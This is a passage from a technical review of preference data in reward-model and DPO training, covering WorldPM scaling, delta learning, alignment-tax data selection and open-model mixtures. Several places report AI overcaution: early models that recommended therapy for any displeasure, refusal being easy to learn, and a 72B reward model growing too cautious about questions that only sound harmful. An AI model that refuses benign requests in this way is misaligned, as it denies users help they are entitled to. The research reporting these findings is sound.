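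Models can also learn overly simple responses from harmlessness data. Some of Bai and colleagues' earlier models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn, and the data rarely showed excellent replies to harmful requests because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply at each turn. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in RLHF.

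### Judgements that improve with size

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They used the answer with more net votes as the chosen response. All three models had the same learning rate and saw each pair once. The table shows how the models' losses on 12 test sets changed during training.

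| Judgement | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting polished answers that are wrong or off-topic | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Objective: picking the correct answer in maths, code, knowledge and instruction-following | No general improvement | Slightly better on two tests, worse on some harder ones | Improved throughout |
| Subjective: matching the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement |

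The objective tests are strong evidence that model size can change how useful a dataset is. More StackExchange pairs lowered the 72B model's loss on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but raised the 7B model's. A rising loss doesn't always mean falling accuracy, though, because loss also rises when a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers.

Style partly explains the flat results on subjective tests. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of validation pairs where the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% where it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and rose on the second. Larger models relied less on length and formatting, which lowered their accuracy on tests whose judges favor long answers. After a correction for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on two of the three subjective tests.

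The choice of benchmark also changed how much data seemed best. The WorldPM team used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each prompt and the reward models to pick one. The 72B reward model's picks scored highest on AlpacaEval after 0.6 million training pairs, but kept improving on Arena-Hard until 10 million. Arena-Hard, unlike AlpacaEval, instructs its judge to value concise answers.

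On a harmlessness test, the loss fell at 1.5B, levelled off at 7B and rose at 72B. The team attributes this partly to the models becoming too cautious about questions that only sound harmful, though they still identified real dangers.

#### The same addition at 7B and 72B

WorldPM also trained reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without training on the StackExchange pairs first. The difference measures how much the StackExchange pairs add at each model size. In the table, "objective" is the average accuracy on five tests with correct answers, and all gains are in percentage points.

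| Dataset used afterwards | Objective, 7B | Objective, 72B | Harmlessness, 7B | Harmlessness, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | +0.8 | +5.3 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | +1.3 | +3.6 | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | +1.2 | +1.3 | +0.9 | −0.5 |

Adding the StackExchange pairs to the two smaller datasets improved objective judgement far more at 72B. With RLHFlow, the gain hardly depended on model size, perhaps because its 800,000 pairs already contained much of the same information. The differences in harmlessness don't follow the gains in objective judgement, though they are small enough to be noise.

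The runs without StackExchange also allow a comparison of whole preference datasets at 7B and 72B, which the DPO studies of dataset rankings lack. RLHFlow beat HelpSteer2 on objective judgement by 3.9 points at 7B and 8.0 at 72B, but trailed it on harmlessness by 9.9 and 9.0 points. At both sizes, the better dataset depended on the ability tested. Model size mainly changed how far RLHFlow led on objective judgement.

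These results come from reward models, so they measure whether a model can recognize better answers, not whether it can write them. RLHFlow is also over 100 times larger than HelpSteer2, so the amount of data may explain much of its lead.

#### Subject and vote margin

The subject of the StackExchange pairs made little difference. A 7B reward model trained only on the mathematics board matched human votes on general chat 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for one trained on the whole site. The website mattered more, since a model trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit matched the votes only 55.1% of the time. The team didn't repeat this comparison at other sizes.

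They also grouped pairs by the difference in votes. Going from a difference of 1 or 2 votes to one of 11 or more raised the RewardBench score from 79.9 to 85.2 but lowered the score on RM-Bench, another reward-model test, from 75.2 to 71.1. The average over five benchmarks hardly changed, from 70.3 to 70.7.

### Contrast and absolute quality

A preference pair can help even when both responses are worse than what the target model would write. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model learns from the difference, or delta, between the responses.

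Their simplest test counted the bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1. The DPO model had learned to write more headings, and wrote far more than the examples contained.

In a realistic test, Tulu-3-8B-SFT was trained on about 265,000 preference pairs. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct wrote every chosen response and the 1.5B version wrote every rejected one, so no judge was used to rank them. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tulu 3 preference data, which was built with much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0.

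Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they roughly matched the target model's own level, but made little difference beyond that.

#### What happens as the target grows

For a simple classifier, Geng and colleagues prove that such training helps, under suitable settings, if

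$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, n > 0$$

$\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the target, the chosen responses' author and the rejected responses' author match the ideal classifier, where 1 is a perfect match. $n$ measures how much the authors' errors reinforce the target's errors. If the target's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, $1-\alpha_0^2$ falls from 0.35 to 0.10, so the same contrast provides about 72% less useful signal.

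A small experiment by Geng and colleagues is consistent with this. They removed the stronger models' responses from UltraFeedback and trained two Llama models on the rest. The table shows the changes in score.

| Target | SFT on chosen responses, average | DPO, average | DPO, MATH | DPO, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −3.8 | +1.2 | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −7.8 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +2.9 |

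Imitating weak answers harmed the 8B model more, but learning from the contrast still helped both models. The average gain from DPO halved, although the gain in instruction-following grew. The differences between the two DPO runs are small enough to be noise.

If the pattern holds for a 70B target, a fixed set of weak responses should remain somewhat useful as contrasts in preference pairs, even for models far too strong to benefit from imitating them. But a 3B model's answers would be far below a 70B model's level, and gains were already smaller when the chosen responses were well below the 8B target's level.

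Some pairs may instead become more useful as the target model grows. Pairing responses from the 72B Qwen model with those from the 32B or 14B model made the 8B target worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching the target to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own. A 70B target might benefit from the same pairs, but they didn't test one.

#### Limits of the simple recipe

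*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports much smaller gains from preference pairs written by just two models than from mixed data. Across five such pairings, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct gained an average of 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 from the mixed preference data made for OLMo-2-1B. Pairs written by a 32B and a 0.6B Qwen3 model added only 0.17 points, so a large size difference between the two models is not enough to produce a large gain.

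The contrast between chosen and rejected responses can also weaken some abilities. In Geng and colleagues' most successful run on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the capability average rose by 6.2 points while the safety average fell from 93.2 to 85.5. The model refused unsafe requests about as often as before (96.3%, against 96.2%), but its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training, fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. This may be because the 3B model that wrote the chosen responses was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model that wrote the rejected ones.

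### Selecting pairs to limit the alignment tax

Alignment training can make a model worse at other tasks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, try to reduce it by choosing pairs with a low combined score on three risks:

- **Margin:** the model already gives one response a much higher probability per token than the other.
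- **Length:** the two responses differ greatly in length.
- **Similarity:** the prompt and chosen response share much of their distinctive vocabulary with general ability tests.

Length matters because DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all of a response's tokens. Suppose training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01 in a 300-token chosen response and a 100-token rejected one. The margin grows by 2 before it is multiplied by $\beta$, although the model has learned nothing about which response is better.

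To test each risk alone, Kim and colleagues split the pairs into fifths by that risk and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. Training on the fifth with the highest margin risk lowered general ability by 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 for the lowest. For length risk, the highest fifth lowered it by 2.2 points and the lowest by 0.4. Similarity had little effect on general ability, but the least similar pairs improved alignment by 3.8 points and the most similar by 1.7.

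The main experiment used the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF separately, with 5% of the pairs (about 2,100 to 2,200) from each. In each cell below, the first number is the change in the average score on five ability tests, and the second is the change in how often the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Target and data | All pairs | Random 5% | Selective DPO, 5% | Kim and colleagues, 5% |
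|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | −5.4 / +3.8 | −2.1 / +3.2 | −5.2 / +5.6 | −0.9 / +4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | −5.4 / +8.7 | −1.1 / +7.0 | −5.4 / +10.5 | −0.9 / +10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | −2.3 / +3.3 | −1.1 / +1.9 | −2.2 / +3.4 | −0.4 / +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | −1.5 / +8.1 | −0.7 / +3.5 | −3.4 / +8.9 | −0.1 / +8.4 |

The method gives a good trade-off between alignment and ability, but much of the reduction in ability loss comes from using less data. Training on a random 5% of the data achieved between 58% and 97% of that reduction. Careful selection made a clearer difference to alignment. Selective DPO also improved alignment, but in three of the four rows it lost almost as much ability as training on all the pairs, and in the fourth it lost more than twice as much, in line with its earlier drop on GSM8K.

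When Llama was trained on all the helpfulness pairs, its instruction-following score fell by 9.9 points and its GSM8K score by 8.6, but its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by only 2.6. The alignment measure is narrow because it isn't based on any answers the trained model writes.

Kim and colleagues didn't vary model size within a family, so their results can't show whether the best selection changes with size. A larger model would probably share part of the selection, because length and similarity are nearly the same for every model, although the margin depends on the target model. Kim and colleagues also tuned the weights on the risks separately for Llama and Qwen, even though the two models were similar in size, so those weights may not transfer to a 70B model.

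The losses seem to conflict with Bai and colleagues' finding that RLHF improved their larger models' general abilities. One likely reason for the difference is that Kim and colleagues started with models that were already instruction-trained, so there was less unused ability for preference training to draw out.

### Preference mixtures in open models

Open post-training reports could show which subjects matter at each model size, but most of their tests use the smaller model. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes final preference mixtures for 8B and 70B models. The developers started with 96,911 pairs that included other models' responses and 19,444 built from their own model's responses, then tested adding prompts for instruction-following, maths and general chat. They ran most of these tests at 8B only. They chose the final mixtures mainly by average score, but also looked for strength in particular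 skills.

*Olmo 3* applies delta learning to a reasoning model. More SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made the model worse, but the same text was useful in DPO when the developers paired it with much weaker responses. This supports the idea that contrast between responses helps a model that has little left to learn by imitation, but the paper doesn't compare the same mixture at two model sizes.

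A model's architecture can make it seem to need different data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using Olmo 3's 7B preference data on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its weights. DPO made the model less accurate than its SFT version, though the same recipe didn't reduce an ordinary model's accuracy. After the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the model's parts, DPO improved its answers and preserved its reasoning.

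A mixture's average gain can also hide which skills improved. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the OLMo-2-1B mixture raised Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's average by 3.2 points and Gemma-2-2B-it's by 3.8. On HumanEval, however, Qwen gained 1.2 points (two problems) and Gemma gained 6.7 (eleven problems). These models come from different families, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

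A direct test would be to train 8B and 70B models on the same mixture with one subject removed at a time, and report safety, helpfulness and reasoning separately. With five subjects, this takes six runs per size, one without each subject and one with the full mixture. Based on the earlier compute estimates, a mixture the size of UltraFeedback would take about 2,000 processor-hours in total with one seed, nearly 90% of it for the 70B runs.
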